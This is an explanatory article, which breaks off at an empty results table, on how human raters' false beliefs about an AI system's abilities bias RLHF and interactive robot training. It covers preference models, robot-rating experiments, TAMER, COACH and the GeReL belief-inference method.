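# Human feedback distorted by raters' mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do

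## How ratings become a reward, and where the rater's beliefs enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write a formula or program that defines good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip. People compare or score samples of the system's behaviour, and training then adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. Here, a rater is anyone whose judgments train or evaluate an AI. The literature also uses "labeler", "annotator" and "evaluator".

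Raters judge behaviour partly against their capability beliefs, meaning their beliefs about what the system can do, how reliably it can do it, and how it would continue from a given point. If these beliefs are wrong, a rater may mark a system down for declining a task it would have botched, or praise it for something it should have avoided, and training on those ratings reinforces the wrong behaviour. Researchers in robotics, language modelling and the psychology of automation have tried to measure this distortion. Some try to remove it by inferring raters' beliefs together with their goals, and others by correcting the beliefs before rating begins.

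### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in its present form. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score each moment of behaviour so that the preferred clips got higher totals. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the AI to increase those scores. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

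The step from choices to numbers uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two clips. If the scores are equal, each clip has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that for a simple reward model this amounts to logistic regression. They also point out that the choices can determine only relative rewards, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

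For language models the usual recipe has three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, collect raters' choices and fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Last, they train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

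where the second term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Every policy π (the rule by which the system chooses what to do) is optimal under the objective above for some reward, which equals β log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train it directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that direct methods make the same assumptions about where preferences come from. A choice based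 on a false belief therefore still affects the policy, but without passing through a reward model first.

Developers no longer rely only on human ratings, and in mathematics and programming they now train models against automatic checkers. But checkers cover a limited share of realistic tasks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists safety-critical decisions, customer service and teaching among the tasks for which a reliable checker is hard or impossible to specify. Developers still buy human data, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away.

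### A vacuum cleaner in numbers

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner built for most floors but not for hardwood, which is so slippery that the robot may get stuck there. With some invented numbers, this example can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Suppose the house has a carpeted bedroom and a hardwood living room. A clean bedroom is worth 3 points to the owner and a clean living room is worth 2, while having to rescue a stuck robot subtracts 1.

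The state is where the robot is and which rooms are clean at a given moment. An action is what the robot does next, such as cleaning the bedroom, returning to its dock or driving into the living room. The domain dynamics describe how actions change the world, including what the robot's body can bring about. Here, they include its wheels slipping on hardwood. The reward function is the owner's points. The return is the sum of rewards up to the end of the run, so cleaning the bedroom and then docking returns 3, while cleaning the bedroom and then driving into the living room returns 3 − 1 = 2.

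Value and advantage depend on the policy. The value of a state is the average return from there onwards, and the advantage of an action is how much better it is than that average. If the robot's policy is to clean the bedroom and then toss a coin between the dock and the living room, the value of being in the hallway with the bedroom done is −0.5, the average of 0 for docking and −1 for the living room. Docking then has an advantage of +0.5, and driving into the living room has an advantage of −0.5. The best policy always docks, so under it the hallway has a value of 0, docking has an advantage of 0, and driving into the living room has an advantage of −1. Advantages measured against the best policy are never positive, because no action beats the best one.

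### Two accounts of what a choice reveals

A rater watches two clips that both begin with the robot cleaning the bedroom. In the docking clip, the robot then returns to its dock. In the hardwood clip, it crosses the threshold of the living room, and the clip ends before its wheels start to slip. To learn from the rater's choice between them, the training procedure needs a preference model, a formula that links a rater's goals to their choices.

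The most common one scores each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards r within the stretch shown:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(Σ₁ r − Σ₂ r)

Here logistic(x) means 1/(1 + e^−x), and Σ₁ is a sum over the steps of clip 1. Each vacuum clip contains 3 points, so the model predicts an even split. The formula does not include the rater's beliefs about the robot. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that this runs against common sense, since a person watching half a chess game judges it by how the rest is likely to go. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example of the same problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip, because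 the scrape has already lowered the reward and the crash has not.

Knox and colleagues proposed scoring clips by regret instead, meaning the total shortfall from the best possible decisions. With A* for the advantage under the best policy, the formula becomes

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(Σ₁ A* − Σ₂ A*)

The sum of optimal advantages is regret with the sign reversed. The docking clip scores 0 and the hardwood clip −1, so a rater who fits this model picks the docking clip 73% of the time. That seems closer to what a sensible owner would do. It also requires far more of the owner, who has to know how the floor affects the wheels and what the best policy would be from every point in the clip. The paper says the model "implicitly assumes humans can identify optimal and suboptimal segments" and concedes that this assumption will hold less well where the rater has less expertise.

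The researchers tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited online, who compared short drives of a delivery van on a grid. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Regret did better, but neither score is impressive, since they correspond to giving a typical recorded answer a probability of roughly 54% and 57%. The conditions also favoured raters with accurate beliefs. Every participant first had lessons in how the van and the grid worked and drove the van themselves. After the rating, they answered questions that tested their understanding of the task, and the researchers discarded the data of those who did badly. Few commercial rating jobs train and test raters this way. The contractors in the 2017 experiments got a task description of one or two sentences.

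RLHF often works well even if raters follow regret while most training assumes partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The fitted "reward" is then really an estimate of the optimal advantage, and training on the exact optimal advantage leads to the same best policies as training on the true reward. Estimation errors can still bias the system towards ending a task early or never ending it. The explanation also holds only if raters judge by the real advantages. If they have the dynamics wrong, the fitted values describe the best behaviour for the system they imagine rather than the actual one.

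### Two owners with false beliefs

Suppose the owner doesn't know about the hardwood problem and thinks the robot can collect 2 points in the living room. The hallway then seems to have a value of 2, which gives docking an advantage of −2 and driving into the living room an advantage of 0. Under the regret formula, the probability that the owner chooses the docking clip falls from 73% to 12%. The owner's goals haven't changed, and 3, 2 and −1 are still the right numbers for them. Yet a reward model fitted to these choices puts the hardwood clip 2 points ahead, and a robot trained on it will drive into the living room and get stuck. This is the first of Gong and Zhang's cases, in which a robot that has covered most of the house apart from the living room gets low marks for doing what it should.

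They also describe the reverse. The robot gets stuck in the living room but still cleans it, though much less efficiently than a working robot would. On the numbers above, that run is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point, while the best policy earns 3, so it deserves a poor mark. But an owner who thinks the robot was designed to clean one room at a time believes it is working as intended and gives it a high mark.

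No uniform adjustment would correct both sets of ratings, since one owner is too harsh and the other too generous. Screening out careless raters wouldn't help either, because both owners could be paying close attention.

### Where a false belief sits in the formula

The owner who has not heard about hardwood is wrong about what the machine can do. In the regret formula, this mistake is an error in the domain dynamics, which are used to calculate the values and advantages.

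A rater can fully understand a machine's abilities and still misjudge what it will do next. An owner who knows that the robot's wheels slip may see it pause at the living room door and expect it to turn back, when its policy is to drive on. The owner is wrong about the policy the robot will follow after the clip ends. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. People shown an unfinished piece of reasoning imagine how it will end, and their preference between two drafts can flip depending on whether that ending is good or bad. The regret formula can't account for this error because it is based on optimal behaviour after the clip. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the one the rater imagines, while Marklund and Van Roy add the rater's estimate of the future return to the partial return. Raters' forecasts do not always harm training. In the racing game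 Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the trained system did better than one trained on the game's actual score with a standard algorithm.

Raters can also be wrong about what the machine has just done. The robot goes behind the sofa and comes out again, and the owner assumes the floor there is clean. Here the error is in the list of states and actions that the formula sums over, and even a complete understanding of the robot's abilities would not correct it. A mild version of this problem came up in the 2017 experiments. The standard reward for the simulated robots penalized large torques (the twisting forces at the joints), which a person watching a video cannot see, so the researchers removed the penalty. After a system trained on human choices failed to learn to beat the first level of the game Qbert, they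 also suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

In a real rating session, these mistakes reinforce one another. An owner who believes the robot can clean hardwood is more likely to assume it has cleaned the living room floor when it comes out of the room.

### Why more ratings do not help

Preference models already allow for inconsistent raters. Under the regret formula, even the owner who knows about the hardwood picks the wrong clip 27% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. These errors are noise, which falls on both sides of the true reward gap and cancels out with enough ratings. But a false belief pushes every choice the same way, so Gong and Zhang call the resulting ratings "biased (not just noisy)".

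In the vacuum example, the true gap between the docking clip and the hardwood clip is +1 point. The table gives the gap that a Bradley-Terry fit would recover from each kind of rater, with the typical random error.

| Number of ratings | Raters who know about hardwood | Raters who do not |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.0 ± 0.45 | −2.0 ± 0.62 |
| 100 | +1.0 ± 0.23 | −2.0 ± 0.31 |
| 10,000 | +1.0 ± 0.02 | −2.0 ± 0.03 |

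Going from 25 ratings to 10,000 shrinks the random error twentyfold in both columns, but the second column stays 3 points from the truth, and the extra data only make the wrong answer look more certain. Allowing for random answers does not correct this error either. If one answer in ten is random, the share of uninformed raters who choose the docking clip rises from 12% to about 16%, still far below half.

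Mixing the two groups helps only while few raters are uninformed. Once the uninformed make up about 38% of the pool, the majority choice flips to the hardwood clip, even though most raters still know about the hardwood. The usual check on data quality, how often raters agree with one another, would favor the wrong group here, because two raters who share the false belief give the same answer 79% of the time, while two who know about the hardwood do so 61% of the time.

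## People who rate and train robots: praise measured against expectation

Researchers in human-robot interaction have put real people in a position similar to that of the two imaginary vacuum owners. They keep the robot the same, change what people expect of it, and compare the ratings. Others have studied people who train a learning agent with praise and blame, and whose view of the agent changes as it improves.

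### Promising more or less of the same machine

Paepcke and Takayama, in *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010), gave 24 people either high or low expectations of a robot. Those with low expectations reported less disappointment afterwards and rated the robot as more competent. The two-by-two design put only about six people in each condition, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Komatsu and Yamada measured the disappointment in *Adaptation gap hypothesis* (2011). Their "adaptation gap" is the ability a user perceives in a machine after using it, minus the ability the user expected beforehand. Twenty students played 100 rounds of a video game in which a coin lay under one of three hills. A robot beside them suggested a hill, either by barking (Sony's robot dog AIBO) or by beeping (a Lego MindStorms robot). An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made their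 suggestions correct 60% of the time.

Nine players expected the robot to manage 43% on average and afterwards thought it had managed 63%. Their liking for it rose by 4.9 points on a 63-point scale. Another ten expected 69% and perceived 51%, and their liking fell by 3.4 points. The published test statistic implies that this split accounts for about 46% of the variation in how much impressions changed, which is a large effect. But the researchers grouped the players afterwards by their answers and did not set their expectations, so a player who came to like the robot for some other reason could also have rated its ability higher.

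People form expectations of a robot even when nobody has promised them anything. In *FFAB*, Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) coined the term "form-function attribution bias" for people's habit of inferring what a robot can do from how it looks. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of people in the UK, also found that a robot's appearance affects the abilities people see in it, and warned that a human-like body may lead them to credit it with too much of a mind. Komatsu and Yamada found no such effect, as their players expected about as much from the Lego robot as from the dog. But with ten people per robot and expectations that varied widely within each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

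A much bigger experiment found an effect in the opposite direction to Paepcke and Takayama's. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. First, each person saw a web page that described the model accurately, or as a better or worse model from the same family. Before the tasks, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for people with an undersold one, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. After the tasks the gap had narrowed, but the oversold models were still rated higher. The description made no detectable difference to the quality of the work.

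These results are compatible if a final rating combines a first impression, which carries over, with a surprise, which pushes the rating the other way. Komatsu and Yamada found both effects. Players who liked the robot more at the start also liked it more at the end, even after the analysis accounted for the direction of the surprise. In the language model experiment, people's impressions rose or fell according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of the finished work predicted almost none of the change. The first impression may have had more influence there because the model's failures were easy to miss. A mediocre acronym can pass for a decent one, but it is obvious when a robot cannot do what someone promised.

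Field data from Japan also suggest that people's earlier opinions of robots persist. Shusuke Komatsu, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) analysed visitors' conversations with a robot on show at the Osaka Expo. Visitors who already thought well of robots gave high ratings however much they talked. Among those with a low opinion of robots, the more active visitors gave lower ratings. This makes ratings harder to correct afterwards, because we cannot tell whether a rating is too high or too low just from knowing that the rater expected too much.

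### Stricter with the better robot

A questionnaire about a whole machine differs from the judgments of single acts that go into training. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to those judgments. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could push the arm onto a better course whenever they liked. They believed the arm was learning from their corrections, but it followed a script that, if left alone, would succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest.

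People corrected the good robot more readily than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot and leave it alone. People made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the good robot's sound attempts, against 2.0% of the poor robot's, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They left 2.8% of the good robot's failures uncorrected, against 11.3% of the poor robot's, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. When the arm's movements were easy to read, they also stepped in about a second earlier with the good robot.

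Wang and colleagues suggest that people judge capable robots strictly and give weak ones the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is another possible explanation, since the poor robot needed 48 corrections and the good one only 16. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is not what tiredness would produce. In an experiment described in UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette*, the computer scientist Laurel Riek had people hang a banner with a robot that sometimes dropped its end. Those who had heard that it might malfunction recovered faster from its mistakes, which fits the suggestion that people are more forgiving of weak robots.

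Many learning algorithms treat the absence of a correction as approval, so missed corrections matter more than needless ones. The published figures conflict on which robot's training this affects more. According to the paper, 7.1% of the good robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, against 4.1% of the poor robot's. But the rates of missed and needless corrections imply roughly 1% for the good robot and 26% for the poor one. If those rates are right, the absence of a correction is much weaker evidence of success for the poor robot, both because it fails more often and because people leave more of its failures uncorrected.

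### Trainers change with the learner

A rater's belief about what the robot can do changes during a training session. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) watched 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The people could only send rewards between −1 and +1 with a mouse, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treated each reward as a score for what had just happened.

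Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which could only have meant "use this next". About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some thought Sophie would learn better from praise.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire and give less feedback over time. In interviews, trainers said they gave more once they realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie did not visibly react to it. They also stopped using a feature for rewarding particular objects once they noticed that it made no difference. The evidence linking these changes to what trainers believed about Sophie comes mostly from the interviews, because the study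 had no comparison group.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) compared two kinds of report given to people teaching a robot. After good news in the first round, 54% of those whose reports took account of what they had meant to teach increased their efforts, compared with 47% of those whose reports covered only performance. By the fifth round, the figures were 29% and 27%. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) criticizes interactive experiments because people in them work around the faults of an imperfect learner, so their feedback partly reflects those workarounds rather than how they would choose to teach.

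### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether a learner's past behaviour changes the feedback people give a single action. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good", and the dog behaved that way for its first two runs. On the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

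Trainers scored each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). For the first step of the third run, trainers of "bad" dogs gave an average of +9.8, trainers of "alright" dogs gave −18.3 and trainers of "good" dogs gave −10.8. The gap between the "bad" and "alright" groups is about 1.2 standard deviations, but the paper does not give the number of participants.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people judge an act against the learner's current policy. The middle group fits this only loosely, because an "alright" dog that takes the "alright" route is doing what it did before, and a trainer who compared it with its past should have given feedback of about zero. Perhaps those trainers expected some improvement after two rounds of training and punished the dog for not showing any. The experiment varied the label and the behaviour together, so we cannot separate the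 effect of what trainers had heard about the dog from the effect of what they had seen.

### TAMER: praise as a value to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. (Bradley Knox later led the work on the regret model.) TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and then does whatever it predicts the trainer will like most. It repeats four steps:

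1. For each action open to it, the agent predicts how much praise the trainer would give.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds, the agent subtracts its prediction from the actual feedback to get an error. If the trainer does nothing, it skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away.
4. It moves its prediction for that action, in that situation, part of the way towards the actual feedback.

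TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, which means it counts only the immediate praise for an action and ignores future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's consequences, so the praise reflects them.

The weak point is step 4, which works best if the same act keeps earning about the same praise. Knox and Stone guessed, without having tested it, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. This would make the feedback a "moving target", so they recommended learning methods that can follow such changes.

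### COACH: praise as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built the moving standard into their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They treat feedback as the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy π:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following π, and V(s) is the value of that state. The standard here is the learner's current behavior, unlike in the regret formula, so it rises as the learner improves.

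After each piece of feedback f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where α is a step size and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of f. COACH stores no estimate of how much praise an action deserves. Without feedback, the policy stays as it is.

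*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to Minecraft agents that learn directly from screen pixels. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generalises the idea beyond human trainers, stating that any training signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

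### Less praise for the same act

The robot vacuum example can show how the two algorithms differ. The robot is in the hallway, and the bedroom is clean. As before, docking is worth 0 and driving into the hardwood living room is worth −1. The robot can also stop where it is, which is worth −0.5 because the owner has to carry it to the dock. Suppose the owner's feedback equals the advantage of each action, measured against how the robot has been behaving.

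Early on, out of every ten times, the robot drives into the living room eight times, docks once and stops once, which gives the hallway a value of −0.85. Later it docks eight times, drives into the living room once and stops once, which raises the value to −0.15.

| Action | Worth | Feedback early on | Feedback later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | +0.85 | +0.15 |
| Stop in the hallway | −0.5 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
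| Drive into the living room | −1 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

Docking is as good as before, but it now gets less than a fifth of the praise it did before. Stopping used to be a welcome improvement and is now a disappointment, much like the "alright" route in the dog experiment.

Suppose a TAMER robot has learned the values in the early column. It docks because docking has the highest prediction, +0.85. The owner, now used to this, responds with a mild +0.15. If each response moves the prediction halfway toward the owner's rating, two of them lower it from 0.85 to 0.50 and then to 0.325. That is below the 0.35 still predicted for stopping in the hallway, so after two rounds of praise the robot abandons the right action and stops there instead. An attentive owner can correct this with a single −0.35, which lowers the prediction for stopping to 0. If the owner has left the room, the robot will keep stopping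 in the hallway.

A robot trained with COACH on the same feedback keeps docking. With one adjustable preference per action and a step size of 1, a single praised docking raises the chance of docking from 10% to 30% early on, and from 80% to 81% later. Fainter praise still raises the chance, but by less.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the TAMER failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for that, it moved forward. They also taught the robot five other behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors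 and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH can exploit.

### When the trainer misjudges the learner's skill

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to see the learner's policy to give exact advantages. They say that in practice trainers estimate the policy from the actions they observe, but leave open how far these estimates differ from the real policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

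Some misjudgments do little harm. Suppose the robot still drives into the living room eight times in ten, but the owner believes it has learned to dock and gives the feedback in the last column. Every figure is then 0.70 too low. COACH's derivation allows for errors that are the same for every action in a given situation. The extra blame for driving in offsets the weaker praise for docking, so the average push on the policy is the same as with accurate feedback.

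That holds only on average, and training sessions can be short. Suppose the owner makes the opposite mistake and still thinks the robot is hopeless when it already docks eight times in ten. If the robot stops in the hallway, it earns +0.35 instead of −0.35. That one response raises the chance of stopping from 10% to 16%, whereas accurate feedback would have cut it to 6%. Over many runs, the generous praise for docking would reverse this effect, but it might not if the owner stays silent about some actions, as a trainer who likes to praise but not to scold might.

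A wrong belief about what the robot will do next is more serious, because it changes the feedback for some actions and not others. Suppose a robot can clean the living room for 2 points without getting stuck if it keeps to a rug along one wall. It currently manages this one time in ten and gets stuck the other nine, so driving in is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, and the robot should dock. An owner who thinks it manages eight times in ten will value driving in at +1.4. The owner then praises the robot for driving in and scolds it for docking, and COACH trains it to enter the living room, where it usually gets stuck. Any estimate above one in three is enough to make the owner prefer driving in.

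If the owner keeps training the robot once it is in the living room, it may eventually become as good at following the rug as the owner believed. The reverse mistake is harder to correct. Suppose the robot has become good at following the rug, but the owner still thinks it succeeds one time in ten. The owner scolds it for driving into the living room, so it goes in less and less, and the owner has fewer chances to see that it has improved.

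## The coffee robot study: inferring what raters want and what they believe

A rating based on a false belief still carries information about the rater's goals, as long as someone can work out the belief. Gong and Zhang, who came up with the vacuum cleaner example, wrote an algorithm that tries to infer both the goal and the belief from ratings alone. They tested it on simulated raters and then on people who rated a coffee-delivering robot. Two years earlier, another group worked on an easier version of the problem, in which the goal is known and only the belief has to be inferred.

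### When the goal is already known

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the way someone acts. It usually assumes that the person knows what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead gave people tasks with known rewards and looked for a belief about how actions affect the environment that would make their mistakes sensible. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may be steering sensibly given a mistaken belief that the road is dry.

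Their method assumes that a person in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,a′)

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects after taking action a. That expectation depends on where they think the action will lead:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the known reward, V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the Q values in the next state s′, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The average uses the person's believed dynamics, T. The algorithm adjusts T until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

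Many beliefs can explain the same actions. If someone only ever steers towards one target, their actions fit the belief that whatever they press takes them there. Reddy and colleagues used several targets so that a single belief had to explain the behaviour on all of them. They gave a simulated user on a 7 by 7 grid false beliefs about what four movement buttons did. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more targets, but inferring them was much harder when the user's confusion varied from square to square. Another simulated user steered a sliding object as if inertia did not exist, and the algorithm correctly inferred that this user believed inertia was zero.

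They then used the inferred beliefs to learn unknown goals. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the confused grid user understood the buttons, learned the wrong rewards from the user's failed attempts. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred belief instead.

Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their actions best fitted a slower version of the game, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where each button press would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the real action that brought it closest to that position. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75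 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' real beliefs, which nobody measured independently. The craft flew 30% slower on average with assistance, which could help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. The study had no comparison in which the craft was equally slow but the assistant ignored the players' beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

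### Estimating both at once

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already described the harder problem, in which both the reward and the belief are unknown. Their method, SERD, looks for the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics that together make a set of demonstrations most probable. This works because choices are evidence about dynamics as well as goals. If a walker keeps taking the long way around a forest, we can guess that the forest is hard to cross without seeing the walker try.

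They tested SERD on simulated walkers crossing terrain taken from satellite images. A step in the intended direction succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. SERD needed fewer demonstrations than methods that estimated the dynamics first and then the reward. But the experiment assumed the walkers knew the real dynamics exactly, so it did not test whether SERD can detect a false belief.

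Reddy and colleagues ran such a test, using a variant of SERD on their confused grid user. The variant did better than chance but much worse than their method, which had first learned the user's belief from tasks with known rewards. They write that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually made the correct belief too hard to learn. Learning raters' beliefs is this harder problem, because the ratings are supposed to reveal the raters' goals.

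### How GeReL works

Gong and Zhang's algorithm is called GeReL, short for Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics. It assumes that a rater imagines the best policy for the robot, given their own goals and beliefs, and marks the robot on how closely it follows that policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot produces a set of random runs, and a person rates each one.
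2. GeReL writes the reward of a state as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, such as whether the robot is wet. Its estimate of the weights w is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whose centre it has to learn and whose width the researchers fix.
3. For every combination of state and action, the rater has some belief about how likely each next state is. GeReL describes its uncertainty about these probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of imaginary observations. A tally of 8 successes and 2 slips, for example, stands for a belief centred on 80% success, and a tally of 80 and 20 stands for the same belief held with more certainty.
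4. GeReL draws many samples, each consisting of one set of weights and one set of believed probabilities. For each sample it calculates the policy that such a rater would expect from the robot.
5. It predicts the rating that each sampled rater would give to each run, and compares the predictions with the real ratings.
6. It shifts the Gaussian and the Dirichlet distributions towards the samples that predicted well, and repeats from step 4 until the estimates settle.

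Step 5 uses this formula for a run of n actions:

predicted rating = top rating × [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the rater's imagined policy gives the action the robot took. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action gets zero. The power 1/n turns the product into a geometric mean, which keeps long runs from scoring lower just because they are long.

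The exact answer to step 6 would be the posterior, the probability of every possible combination of goal and belief given the ratings. This is too complicated to calculate, so GeReL uses variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution q to come as close to the posterior as possible. It does this by maximising

average over q of [log P(ratings | w, Θ) + log prior(w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

where Θ stands for all the believed probabilities. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The other two keep q close to the prior, meaning the assumptions about goals and beliefs that the researchers made before seeing any ratings. GeReL uses a "black-box" version of the technique, which estimates the direction of improvement by scoring random samples and so needs no formula for how the imagined policy changes with w and Θ.

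### One rating by hand

To see how the rating formula works, suppose the vacuum cleaner can start by cleaning the bedroom or docking immediately. If it cleans the bedroom, it can then dock or drive into the hardwood living room. We watch it clean the bedroom and then dock. The top rating is 10.

For an owner who knows about the hardwood, cleaning the bedroom leads to 3 points and docking immediately leads to 0, so the imagined policy cleans the bedroom with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or 95%. In the hallway, it still docks with probability 73%. The predicted rating is 10 × √(0.95 × 0.73) = 8.3.

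An owner who thinks the robot can clean hardwood expects 2 more points from the living room. Cleaning the bedroom now gets 99% and docking afterwards gets only 12%, so the predicted rating is 10 × √(0.99 × 0.12) = 3.4.

Suppose an algorithm receives the rating of 3.4 and assumes that the owner understands the robot. It can then explain the low rating only through the owner's goals. The numbers fit if a stuck robot is worth +2 to the owner, which would mean the owner likes it when the robot gets stuck. GeReL can also consider that the owner is mistaken about hardwood. Both explanations predict exactly 3.4, so the choice between them depends on the prior and on ratings of other runs.

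If two actions are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of at most 50%, so a robot that faces such a choice at every step can behave perfectly and still score no more than half the maximum. The formula also scores the robot's choice of actions and ignores luck, so a robot that sensibly picks up the coffee and then spills it loses no marks for the spill. Real raters may well mark the robot down for spills, and some of the runs in the coffee study included them.

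### Simulated raters with the controls mixed up

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7 by 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some of the simulated raters wrongly believed that the "up" and "down" actions were reversed. The others believed that "up" moved the robot left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down. With 49 squares and four actions, GeReL had to estimate 196 sets of believed probabilities as well as the reward.

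They compared GeReL with three other methods. One was a version of SERD adapted to learn from ratings. Another, GeReL−, was the same as GeReL except that it assumed the raters understood the robot. The last, MaxEnt-IRL, is a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that makes the same assumption. It learned from demonstrations of what the raters expected the robot to do, because it cannot use ratings.

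| Method | Error in reward (reversed / all wrong) | Error in belief | Error in expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
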